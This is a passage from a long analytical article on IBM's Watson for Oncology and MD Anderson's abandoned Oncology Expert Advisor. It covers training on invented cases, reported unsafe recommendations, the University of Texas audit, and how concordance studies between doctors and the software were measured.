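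Doctors who reviewed Watson's advice sometimes found it out of date. In the Thai study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, a panel of oncologists compared Watson's options with the treatments patients had received. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel judged both to be out of date.

### The wrong study for the patient

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, noticed another result of the design. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson cited had tested the drug on such patients.

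Kang could not find out from the software why Watson had recommended the drug for his patient. If a doctor in New York prefers a taxane for certain patients without lymph node involvement, the training records the preference as a color. The doctor may have a good reason, such as the size of the tumor, but the training does not include it. The search then looks for articles about the drug and the disease, and may return the best-known trial even if that trial enrolled a different kind of patient.

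The six doctors who tried the pilot in 2014 asked for more information on how the software scored and ranked treatments, and Zauderer and colleagues wrote that they planned to provide it. Four years later, Keikes and colleagues still called the product a "black box" because users could not see its reasoning and IBM had not published enough for outsiders to check it.

The articles were still useful to some doctors. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center told STAT that they saved his colleagues from searching the literature to compare treatments. Uhn Lee of Gil Medical Center in South Korea gave patients a printed packet with their options and the relevant research, so they could read about the treatments and perhaps disagree with the doctor.

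### Advice from around the world

Some customers thought the recommendations came from around the world. At Jupiter, K. Adam Lee, the medical director of thoracic oncology, said the hospital told patients that using Watson was "a worldwide consultation". Kerri Ward, an oncology nurse there, agreed and mentioned the 300 journals it drew on, though she also knew Sloan Kettering supplied the clinical information. Robert Garrett, chief executive of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, believed the database held the colon cancer treatments that doctors around the world had found most effective.

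Watson for Oncology's treatment recommendations did not come from its library, though the library's size made it easy to assume they did. By December 2015 the library held nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*.

Sloan Kettering was open about its role. Science-Based Medicine quotes a page on the hospital's website that called the hospital "Watson Oncology's teacher", and IBM celebrated the partnership in its press releases. But a customer could know that Sloan Kettering had trained Watson and still think the training had only taught it how to read medicine. Even Kris had encouraged the impression that Watson drew on broader evidence. In The ASCO Post's 2013 article *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*, he said that doctors could benchmark their decisions against an expansive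 network "looking at all the medical data".

The misunderstanding could affect care, because a patient who hears that a worldwide consultation supports the doctor's plan may stop looking for a second opinion. The patient has actually received something close to the view of a few specialists at one American hospital, which is worth having but isn't a worldwide consultation.

### The dispute about bias

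STAT asked Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, about the problem of relying on one hospital. "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," she replied. This was wrong about Watson for Oncology, because its recommendations came from the doctors who trained it, and adding another million articles to its library would not have changed them. IBM later told STAT that DiSanzo had been talking about Watson in general.

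Seidman took the opposite position and called it "a very unapologetic bias". He said the hospital followed clinical evidence where it existed, and that vast experience was the next best thing where it didn't. A doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer would benefit from the judgment of people who have treated thousands of patients with it. This was also close to IBM's commercial idea, which MIT Technology Review described as turning cancer expertise into a commodity.

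A cancer surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine found both answers laughable, arguing that experience without trials can keep doctors attached to treatments that don't work. Memorial Sloan Kettering also helped choose the literature in Watson's library, and doctors tend to choose papers that support what they already do. The hospital's patients are unusual too, since a famous specialist hospital attracts wealthier people than average and many with rare or advanced cancers. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, feared that software trained on such patients would learn "race, gender, and class bias" and make that bias harder to see.

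Doctors outside the United States had more practical complaints. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that includes the oncology department at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, told IBM that the product gave too much weight to American studies. His hospital dropped it after local doctors agreed with its advice in only about a third of cases. In Taiwan, where doctors use the same guidelines as Americans, patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. South Korean researchers reported that their national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

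Keikes and colleagues measured the American slant in one situation, the choice of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. They invented 190 patients to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline and entered them all into Watson. In 69 cases (36 percent), Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not support. It never recommended chemotherapy that the American NCCN guideline did not support, but it did not always match that guideline either. They scored the agreement in each case on a scale from −12 to +12, and the scores against the NCCN guideline ranged from −4 to +12, with a median of +5.

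IBM answered that hospitals could customize the product for local practice and that it had recruited international advisers. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand customized it, for example by adding Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who managed the program there, found that the doctors then had little use for Watson's advice because they had supplied it themselves.

Chen thought the customized version was far more valuable at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which Chen's company partly owned and which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. This is probably the best case for the product, since American bias matters less when the alternative is a generalist with little cancer training. An error would also be most dangerous there, because nobody on the staff could easily recognize it.

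### Synthetic cases

On 25 July 2018 Ross and Swetlitz published a second story in STAT, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. It drew on parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, who left the company in August 2017. The slides had circulated widely among the division's managers.

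According to the slides, doctors had trained Watson for Oncology on synthetic cases, meaning patients they had invented. One or two doctors had provided the recommendations for each type of cancer, though the bladder cancer session had three. In July 2017, the number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Norden noted that the team had chosen the numbers "without statistical input".

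These training sets were small compared with the roughly 25,000 old clues the Jeopardy! system had learned from. At Seidman's rate of five to seven minutes per case, one doctor could have entered all the ovarian cases in 9 to 12 hours. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, and the breast cancer module used 270 characteristics. Many combinations never occur or make no difference to treatment, but many patients must still have resembled none of the training cases.

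Bach, Zauderer and colleagues, from the hospital and its partners, initially disclosed the use of invented patients in a conference abstract, *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), calling the cases "manufactured". Later descriptions were much less clear, and some suggested that Watson was learning from the hospital's real patients.

| Date | Who gave the account | What the software learned from |
|---|---|---|
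| 2012 | Pat Skarulis, in InformationWeek | Planned: a database covering 1.2 million patients |
| March 2013 | The ASCO Post | The hospital's own anonymized records |
| 2013 | Bach and colleagues | 420 manufactured and 525 anonymized lung cancer cases |
| February 2017 | IBM's website, quoted by STAT | "Thousands of historical cases" and thousands of hours of the hospital's work |
| July 2017 | Norden's slides, quoted by STAT | 106 to 635 synthetic cases for each cancer |
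| About May 2018 | John Kelly, quoted by STAT | "All of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results" |
| July 2018 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, quoted by STAT | Historical cases at first, then synthetic ones |

Kelly's account is the hardest to defend, because Watson for Oncology was not trained on the results of treatment. IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, said in September 2017 that companies must be transparent about the data used to train systems like Watson.

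The hospital gave reasonable arguments for inventing patients. Cancer treatment changes quickly, and old records show how doctors treated people under the standards of the time. An invented case can use the current standard and include several acceptable treatments, while a record shows only the one the patient received. Keikes and colleagues also used invented patients in their test, because the next hundred patients at a real clinic may include no unusual cases.

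Experts STAT consulted were divided. Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted to see evidence that the invented patients resembled real ones. Jana Eggers, who ran the AI company Nara Logics, asked why anybody would make up patients when real ones were available. Nigam Shah, also at Stanford, was more concerned about the doctors. He said customers believed they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital when it came from only a small part of it.

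Shah's objection seems the stronger one. Using real records instead of invented patients would have exposed the software to messier cases, which matters a good deal, and would have made IBM's descriptions more accurate. But by themselves, the records would still have taught the software what the hospital's doctors chose to do without showing which treatments worked.

### "Unsafe and incorrect"

The slides also reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden wrote that the hospital's advice sometimes departed from the NCCN guidelines and reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". In the Dutch test on colon cancer, Watson also did not always match the guidelines, but it never suggested chemotherapy that they did not support.

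In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. In the United States, bevacizumab carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind, that it could cause severe or fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who were already bleeding seriously. Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, told STAT that any algorithm that makes a dangerous recommendation is extremely worrying.

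This man was very probably not a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation was part of IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. Many headlines referred to unsafe advice "for cancer patients", so newspaper readers could easily have missed this. A dangerous answer in a test is still a serious finding, particularly as the product was already on sale, although tests are meant to find such answers.

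A doctor at Jupiter told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—". The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but "we can't use it for most cases". Some of IBM's developers and oncologists had told Norden privately that the product was "very limited". In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors liked Watson so much that they would revolt if she took it away.

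Both accounts may be partly true, because doctors used the product in very different hospitals. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India, for instance, was enthusiastic. His tumor board could discuss only one case for every five it had to leave out, and Watson could recommend treatments for all of them. But DiSanzo was speaking publicly for a company whose managers had seen the complaints.

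IBM called the story "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said it had improved the software using customer feedback, had released eleven updates in the past year, and now covered 13 cancers. It also said its cancer and genomics products together had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. These figures are evidence against the charge that the product had stopped developing, but they don't show how often its advice was unsafe, either in 2017 or after the updates.

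Caitlin Hool, a spokeswoman for Memorial Sloan Kettering, said the slides reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building the product. She said that Watson gave safe options, that a doctor had to make the final decision, and that the tool was not equivalent to the care patients received at the hospital. STAT had earlier described the product as the hospital "in a portable box", and some customers had bought it expecting something like that.

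Nobody has reported that Watson for Oncology harmed a patient. STAT found no mention of harm in the documents. Morris went further and wrote that no patients were harmed, which is harder to support because the product did not track what happened to patients. Doctors reviewed the advice before acting on it, which makes serious harm less likely, but a poor recommendation that a doctor accepted might never have come to light.

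Norden's slides suggested two ways to improve the product. IBM could add many more cases that reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers. Or it could base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them for each country, and label where the hospital's practice differed. The second would have addressed many of the foreign doctors' complaints and shown users when they were getting one hospital's opinion. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted either, but IBM said in its reply that the recent updates included national guidelines for cancers ranging from colon to liver.

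## Why did MD Anderson abandon its Watson project?

MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, the cancer adviser it began building with IBM in 2012, and never put it into clinical use. University of Texas auditors examined the project's contracts and payments in detail but did not judge whether the software worked. Most of the evidence on whether it worked comes from the people who built it.

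### How a small pilot grew

Lynda Chin, who headed the hospital's department of genomic medicine, told the auditors that she wanted to use the technology from the *Jeopardy!* match to improve cancer treatment and took the idea to IBM. The first contract, signed in June 2012, was for $2.4 million. It covered a pilot that would analyze MD Anderson's own data, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*, which quotes the audit. Version 1.0 was for lower-risk patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells, and which can turn into leukemia.

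The partners added five more types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, and they extended IBM's contract 12 times, according to CIO, a magazine for technology managers. The consulting firm PwC started with a contract of less than $3 million for a business plan and ended up with more than $20 million. If the tool had gone into regular use, MD Anderson would have paid IBM about a third of the value it gained from the tool, with a minimum of $450,000 a month. In the newsletter post *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore quotes this clause as evidence that the project was a commercial venture as well as a medical one.

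The Texas Tribune reported that in October 2013 the hospital demonstrated the tool on a system loaded with 25,000 leukemia cases. *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson* (2014), the project's conference abstract, gives a training set of 400 cases. Both figures may be right if the larger one counts every record in the system, but the smaller one better indicates how many cases the tool had learned from.

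The researchers then tested the tool on 200 leukemia cases and compared its suggestions for standard treatment with what MD Anderson's doctors had decided. It was right 82.6 percent of the time by that measure. They also reported a false positive rate of 2.9 percent and a false negative rate of 0.4 percent, but they used unusual definitions. A false positive was a wrong answer given with high confidence, and a false negative was a right answer given with low confidence. Wrong answers given with low confidence counted as neither, which probably explains most of the gap between these rates and the 17 percent of answers that were wrong.

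Some of the hospital's doctors were impressed. Koichi Takahashi, a leukemia specialist, told the *Washington Post* in June 2015 that the tool's ability to pull together a patient's history was amazing, and said, "He beats me", according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, an article on the site Voicebot.

### Reading a patient's record

The adviser trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering usually relied on somebody typing in the patient's details, but the MD Anderson team wanted software that would find those details in the hospital's records. Chin told STAT, in an investigation that Scientific American republished, that the team spent countless hours on this. Doctors use acronyms and shorthand, make mistakes, and each have their own style of writing. She said that getting software to read a record had turned out to be "a lot harder than anyone thought".

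The following note is invented, but real ones have the same problems. Suppose a doctor wrote it in January 2016:

> 68F, NSCLC dx 3/14, stage IIIA, s/p RUL lobectomy, adj cis/pem x4 (C3 held 1 wk, low ANC). No prior chemo. CT 9/15 new liver lesions. Carbo/pem started 10/15, switched to nivo after 2 cycles for PD. Father d. stage IV lung ca. Cont current tx.

An oncologist could easily follow this case history. A 68-year-old woman learned in March 2014 that she had lung cancer. Surgeons removed the upper lobe of her right lung, and she then had four rounds of chemotherapy with cisplatin and pemetrexed, one of them a week late because her white blood cells were low. In September 2015 a scan showed that the cancer had apparently spread to her liver. Two rounds of a similar combination failed to stop it, so her doctor switched her to nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumors.

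A program that looks for key words could get almost all of this wrong:

| What the adviser needs to know | What a simple program might extract | What the note means |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | IIIA, or IV | IIIA when doctors found it, but it has since spread, so she now needs treatment for stage IV disease. The "IV" in the note is her father's. |
| Earlier chemotherapy | None | Two courses. "No prior chemo" is left over from a note written before the first. |
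| Why she stopped the second course | Parkinson's disease | "PD" here means progressive disease, a cancer that is still growing. |
| Current treatment | Carboplatin and pemetrexed, the last drugs with a start date | Nivolumab, which she started about six weeks after that date. |

The date of the switch isn't in the note, so a reader has to know that a cycle of this chemotherapy usually lasts three weeks and count forward from October. The mistakes would matter because her next treatment depends on which drugs have already failed, and many clinical trials only accept patients who have had a certain number of earlier treatments.

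The project's own results show the same pattern. Simon, DiNardo and colleagues, a group from MD Anderson and IBM, published them in 2019 in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*. They measured how well the tool extracted facts from records using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool scored 90 to 96 percent on facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but 63 to 65 percent on facts that do, such as the order of a patient's treatments. If precision and recall were about equal, the tool missed more than a third of the entries in a typical treatment history, and more than a third of the entries it listed were wrong.

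Building treatment timelines from patients' records was still difficult years later. Yao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on chemotherapy timelines, and the best reached an F1 score of 77 percent, 16 points below a system trained specifically for the task. The models included LLaMA 3.1 and Mixtral, which are old as of late 2026, so current ones may well do better.

Simon and colleagues' tool did much better at the next step, suggesting treatments from the profiles it had built. It found 99.9 percent of the approved treatments it should have suggested, and 88 percent of its suggestions were correct. It also found 97.9 percent of the clinical trials a patient could enter, and 96.9 percent of the trials it suggested were correct. It could probably do this despite handling timelines poorly because the diagnosis alone rules out most drugs. The diagnosis would help less with a patient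 like the woman in the invented note, whose doctor also has to know which drugs she has already had. The researchers tested the tool only on past records, so the scores don't show how it would affect current patients' care.

### The switch to Epic

The hospital piloted the Oncology Expert Advisor internally for leukemia and lung cancer while it still kept its records in a system called ClinicStation. In 2016 it replaced ClinicStation with Epic, a commercial system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to it. Each records system stores notes, test results and drug orders in its own way, so a program written to find a patient's last chemotherapy in one has to be changed to find it in the other.

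The tool's medical knowledge had also become outdated. According to Ars Technica, oncology staff told the auditors that testing could not resume until the team updated the drug protocols and clinical trial data and connected the tool to Epic. IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. By then, its agreement with the hospital described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and barred doctors from treating patients with it, except as needed for testing.

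### Too few similar patients

Chin told STAT that the biggest obstacle was having too few patients. She wanted Watson to find patterns that doctors had missed, such as a group of patients who respond unusually well to a drug or who suffer a particular side effect. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was "still not a very big number".

As a made-up example, suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 patients have advanced cancer, and 5 percent of those, or 200, have a particular mutation. Perhaps 60 of them have already tried the same initial drug without success. If doctors then gave drug A to half of these 60 and drug B to the other half, and 18 of the 30 on A did well compared with 12 of the 30 on B, A would look much better, but a difference that size could easily be luck.

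Even MD Anderson, with the largest leukemia practice in the country, had this problem. The hospital was pleased to have collected data on more than 1,300 newly diagnosed leukemia patients, against a goal of 1,000, according to its own *A revolutionary war against cancer*. Dinsmore reports that the hospital saw only about 300 patients a year with myelodysplastic syndrome, the disease it had chosen to start with.

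Watson had no network of institutions supplying it with records, though pooling them with other hospitals was the obvious solution. MD Anderson had planned pilots at two other hospitals, but they never happened, according to a Forbes account quoted by Best Practice AI. Chin told the auditors that the potential partners lacked interest and that security reviews of the cloud database had taken too long. Dinsmore's plausible guess is that hospitals refused to upload their patients' records to a system run by somebody else.

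### What the auditors examined

The University of Texas System, which MD Anderson belongs to, carried out the audit in the fall of 2016 and published it on 31 January 2017. It covered contracting, procurement and compliance with the university's rules. The auditors left out project management and the tool's development, and warned readers not to take the report as an opinion on its "scientific basis or functional capabilities". An outside consultant was reviewing those.

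The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the project's total cost at $62.1 million. IBM received $39.2 million of that and PwC $21.2 million, according to Best Practice AI. Ars Technica puts PwC's share at nearly $23 million, but that figure equals the total minus the payments to IBM, so it probably includes smaller payments to others.

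MD Anderson had awarded only one of the project's seven service agreements through competitive bidding. The other six were worth $51.4 million, and the hospital had not formally justified two of them. Chin had signed a change to one contract without authority. Some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's Board of Regents. The hospital had also spent donations before receiving them, leaving the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

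The auditors checked a sample of ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for two. For three more, they found only emails discussing the invoice. For another four, staff remembered giving verbal approval but had no documents. The auditors found no conclusive evidence that anyone had reviewed the tenth before the hospital paid it.

These findings are about paperwork, but they bear on whether IBM and PwC delivered what they had promised. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, accepted that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they completed the original work. He said the goals had changed during the research, and the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the new ones.

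### How Chin and IBM replied

Chin disputed much of this. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called the unauthorized signature "genuinely a mistake" that staff had quickly corrected. She said the contractors had met their deliverables, though these were not identical to what the contracts had described 18 months earlier. She said of the tool, "It is a success technically. It can deliver what we designed it to do."

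Chin's main disagreement with the auditors was over their view that the hospital's IT department should have overseen the work. She considered the project a donor-funded experiment and thought the rules for IT projects did not apply. She also pointed out that the hospital's senior IT managers had attended the weekly meetings and could have objected. Chin had a reasonable case for treating the early pilot as research. Making the tool work with Epic, the hospital's main records system, was plainly an IT job, so her case was much weaker by that stage. But she had left MD Anderson in April 2015, so she was not solely responsible for the failure to adapt the tool to Epic.

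Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president and Chin's husband, told employees that he had put the project on hold to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". This is a strange explanation, since the hospital had already paid PwC millions of dollars for a business plan. DePinho resigned soon after the audit came out. CIO linked his resignation to the Watson project, though the hospital was also struggling with the cost of moving to Epic, which it had estimated at $405 million in extra expenses and lost revenue.

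IBM correctly emphasized that the auditors had not assessed the technology, but it also used the audit as evidence that the technology worked, announcing that "as reported in the state's finding" Watson had been 90 percent accurate in lung cancer. The auditors had only repeated a statement by the hospital's oncology staff that an internal pilot had come close to 90 percent. IBM also told Forbes that the tool "could have been deployed", according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement in which the tool was described as not ready for clinical use.

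IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The finished products were separate, but IBM had originally hoped that one project would help the other. The 2012 contract with MD Anderson required the pilot to help both parties understand how its data might go into an oncology product that IBM was developing with the insurer WellPoint.

### How much of the failure was technical?

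MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) attributed the breakup mainly to internal struggles over how the hospital managed and funded the project. Dinsmore goes further and rejects each of Chin's technical explanations. If the messy records had been insurmountable, Dinsmore argues, the team would not have worked with them for months and then asked for another $14 million to add five kinds of leukemia. Dinsmore also argues that if a shortage of patients doomed the project, the hospital should never have started it, since it knew how many patients it had.

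The argument about records is not very convincing. Teams often expand a project before they have solved its hardest problem, and the scores that Simon and colleagues published in 2019 show that the tool still could not reliably reconstruct a patient's treatment history. Dinsmore's argument about the shortage of patients is stronger. The shortage was a reason not to promise new discoveries, but it did not prevent the hospital from building a tool that suggested standard treatments, and the pilot results suggest that the team came fairly close to doing so.

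Poor management therefore explains most of the cost and the timing. The hospital kept adding cancers before it had used the tool for the first one, let the tool fall out of date, and changed its records system without updating the tool to work with the new one. With better management, the hospital might have had a tool that gave useful advice on a few cancers, provided that a doctor checked the patient's history first, but it still would not have had the patients that Chin needed to find new patterns.

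After IBM withdrew, MD Anderson invited bids from other companies and did not exclude IBM. It also continued a separate program, begun at about the same time as the Watson project, to collect 1,700 types of clinical data on every patient. Andy Futreal, the scientist in charge, told MIT Technology Review that machine learning could start "once we have the data in place".

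## Did doctors agree with Watson for Oncology, and what does agreement show?

Doctors usually chose a treatment that Watson for Oncology also listed as acceptable, but the rate varied widely by hospital, cancer and the way researchers counted. Nearly all the published research measured concordance, the percentage of cases in which the software's advice matched the doctors' decision. High concordance shows that the advice resembled what the doctors were already doing, but not whether either was right.

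The largest collection of results is in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review that Fiona Wu and colleagues published in July 2026. They found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States, and reported that concordance between doctors and Watson ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. The low figure comes from only 95 Korean breast cancer patients, and the high figure from only 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer, 23 of whom received a treatment that Watson accepted. The review also lists a result below its stated range, 11.9 percent (5 of 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer).

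*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies covering 2,463 patients. The doctors chose a treatment that Watson recommended in 52.7 percent of cases. Also counting treatments that Watson marked "for consideration" raised the figure to 81.5 percent, but this covers only 1,807 patients, because the largest Korean study had not reported its results in enough detail. Including that study's published total for acceptable treatments would have lowered the average to about 77 percent.

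These averages leave out the Danish hospital where doctors agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases. The public learned of that result from the STAT investigation in Scientific American, not from a medical journal. According to the 2026 review, studies that find low agreement, particularly those of commercial products like Watson, may be less likely to be published. A hospital that tries the software, finds little agreement and cancels has little reason to write a paper about it, so the published averages are probably too high.

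### How the studies counted a match

In most of the studies, researchers took the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, and somebody typed the details into Watson. They then looked up each patient's actual treatment in Watson's list. It could be green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration"), red ("not recommended") or missing altogether. Most researchers counted the first two as matches:

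concordance = (green cases + orange cases) / all cases × 100

Others counted only green, which could give a much lower figure. In the best-known study, on 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal Hospitals in India, 62 percent of the treatments were green and 31 percent were orange, so concordance was either 62 or 93 percent depending on the method. People usually quote the higher figure, and IBM promoted an early version of it, 90 percent, on its blog.

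Both definitions are defensible, but they measure different things. Green marked the treatments that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred, so counting only green as agreement shows whether a hospital shared their preferences. Counting orange as well shows whether the hospital's choice was on a list of reasonable options, and a longer list makes agreement more likely. A program that marked every standard treatment orange would score close to 100 percent without helping doctors choose among them.

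Three of the Korean studies come from Gil Medical Center in Incheon, the first hospital in the country to introduce Watson for Oncology. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) covered colon cancer. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) was a smaller study that included rectal cancer. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) looked at advanced stomach cancer. Similar studies in China include *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), on stomach cancer in Qingdao, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021), on colorectal cancer in Shanghai.

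| Study | Patients | Green only | Green or orange | IBM's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal Hospitals, India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% | IBM staff among the authors |
| Lee and colleagues, Korea, colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% | No IBM authors |
| Kim and colleagues, Korea, colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% | No IBM authors |
| Choi and colleagues, Korea, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% | No IBM authors |
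| Tian and colleagues, China, stomach | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% | No IBM authors |
| Aikemu and colleagues, China, colorectal | 250 | 80.8% | 91% | No IBM authors; a Chinese company supplied the software |

Concordance also depends on which patients a study includes. Tian and colleagues started with 373 patients and removed 63 because Watson did not cover their cases. This is normal practice, but a doctor who consults the software about such a patient gets no advice to agree with. If those 63 counted as mismatches, concordance would fall from 54.5 to about 43 percent. The Shanghai researchers also left out patients whose cases Watson did not cover, along with any who had refused standard treatment.

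Some methods could only raise the measured agreement. Tian and colleagues mention an earlier breast cancer study, apparently the Indian one, in which concordance rose from the 70s to 93 percent after the doctors took a second, blinded look at the cases where they had disagreed with Watson. The second look was reasonable, because some of the original decisions were a few years old and treatment had changed. But nobody reviewed the cases where the doctors and Watson had agreed, some of which might have become disagreements.

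During the Shanghai study, Aikemu and colleagues reviewed the mismatches after the first 100 patients and sent suggestions to the people maintaining Watson, such as not recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. Most of their suggestions led to updates, and concordance then rose in most treatment groups. This was a sensible way to improve the product, and it shows that IBM could respond to foreign customers. It also means that some of the 91 percent concordance reflects changes made to suit the hospital doing the grading.

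Finally, some agreement happens by chance. Kim and colleagues checked how often each side's choices met the American NCCN guidelines. The hospital team's did in 67 of 69 cases, and Watson's did in 64. Two sides that nearly always follow a guideline will nearly always get the same verdict, even if they choose independently. With these numbers it would happen in about 90 percent of cases. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

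kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The researchers reported a kappa of 0.255, which corresponds to an observed agreement of about 93 percent. They called this fair agreement, which sounds much less impressive than 93 percent.

### Drugs, insurance and local guidelines

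Stomach cancer was the biggest problem for agreement because East Asian and American doctors treat it differently. *Use of a cognitive computing system* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), an early abstract that the Korean hospital wrote with several IBM co-authors, reported 49 percent agreement. Andrew Norden of IBM said that Korean guidelines differed from practice at Memorial Sloan Kettering, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*.

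The Qingdao study supports this. Watson had marked the doctors' treatment red in only 16 of the 107 mismatches. In the other 91, the treatment was not on Watson's list, and in 55 of those it was SOX, which combines oxaliplatin with a drug called S-1. Doctors use S-1 routinely in China, Japan and Korea but not in the United States. If Watson had listed SOX as an alternative, concordance would have risen from 54.5 to 77.9 percent. At Gil, the doctors' choice wasn't green in 38 cases, and in 19 of those they gave S-1 alone after surgery.

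In other cases Watson recommended drugs that patients couldn't get. According to the 2026 review, a Chinese study found 77 percent concordance for 200 patients with earlier breast cancer but only 27.5 percent for 102 patients whose cancer had spread. About 30 of the 74 mismatches in the second group involved CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cancer cells from dividing, which Chinese regulators had not yet approved. In about 32 more, Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the doctors preferred a combination. Even if the CDK4/6 inhibitors had been approved and the doctors had always used them, concordance would have reached only about 57 percent.

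Insurance coverage could change the concordance rate without any change in the software. Among the Korean patients with metastatic colon cancer, concordance was 64.2 percent before national insurance began paying for biologic drugs and 20.3 percent afterward, according to the 2026 review. The biologics, cetuximab and bevacizumab, are antibodies that doctors add to chemotherapy. Korean doctors prescribed them once patients could afford them, while Watson still put older chemotherapy first. Lee and colleagues list this among the main reasons for the mismatches. They ran patients from 2009 to 2016 through Watson retrospectively, so concordance probably fell because the doctors' prescriptions changed, not Watson's advice.

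At the same hospital, three of the stomach cancer patients turned down a biologic drug that Watson did recommend, because insurance would not cover it. Watson's advice was behind Korean practice for one cancer and too expensive for the other. This is hard to fix with a general rule such as "recommend cheaper drugs". Somebody would have to enter what each country's insurance covers for each cancer and keep that information up to date.

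Cost and drug approval are less likely to explain the Danish result, because Denmark is a rich country with public health care. The doctors' complaint about American studies is closer to a disagreement about medicine.

### Older patients and missing information

Agreement was usually lower for older patients. Lee and colleagues found that Watson agreed with doctors for 20.2 percent of colon cancer patients aged 70 or over and 63.8 percent of younger ones. In the Indian study, patients aged 75 and over were far less likely to have received a treatment that Watson accepted. Doctors often give frail patients milder treatment than the standard in guidelines, while Watson tended to recommend the standard treatment. The oncologists in Shanghai noticed this, as did a cancer center in New Jersey that tried the system on older women with breast cancer.

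Watson sometimes recommended less aggressive treatment than doctors did. Kim and colleagues found that it did not recommend oxaliplatin for colorectal cancer patients over 70, because the drug can damage nerves. For some patients with stage II colon cancer, it suggested only monitoring where most doctors would probably have given chemotherapy.

The 23.2 percent at the bottom of the review's range has another cause. In *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, Kim et al. (2018) studied women with a common type of breast cancer. Doctors often order a gene expression assay for this cancer, a test of which genes are active in the tumor, to help decide who can safely avoid chemotherapy. The researchers concluded that Watson had "limited clinical utility" for these patients without the assay. With it, specificity rose from 21.4 to 80 percent. Specificity is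 the share of patients who don't need a treatment for whom the software correctly advises against it. Any doctor would also have done worse without the test, so the low figure is partly unfair as a measure of Watson.

Doctors sometimes thought that Watson was wrong, so differences between countries can't account for all the disagreement. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, concordance was 56 percent, and the 2026 review gives the reasons doctors offered for the mismatches. In 48 percent, their clinical judgment differed. In 33 percent, they said that Watson's advice did not fit the NCCN guidelines, which were supposed to be one of its sources. Treatments unavailable in China explained 11 percent, and treatments missing from Watson explained 8 percent.

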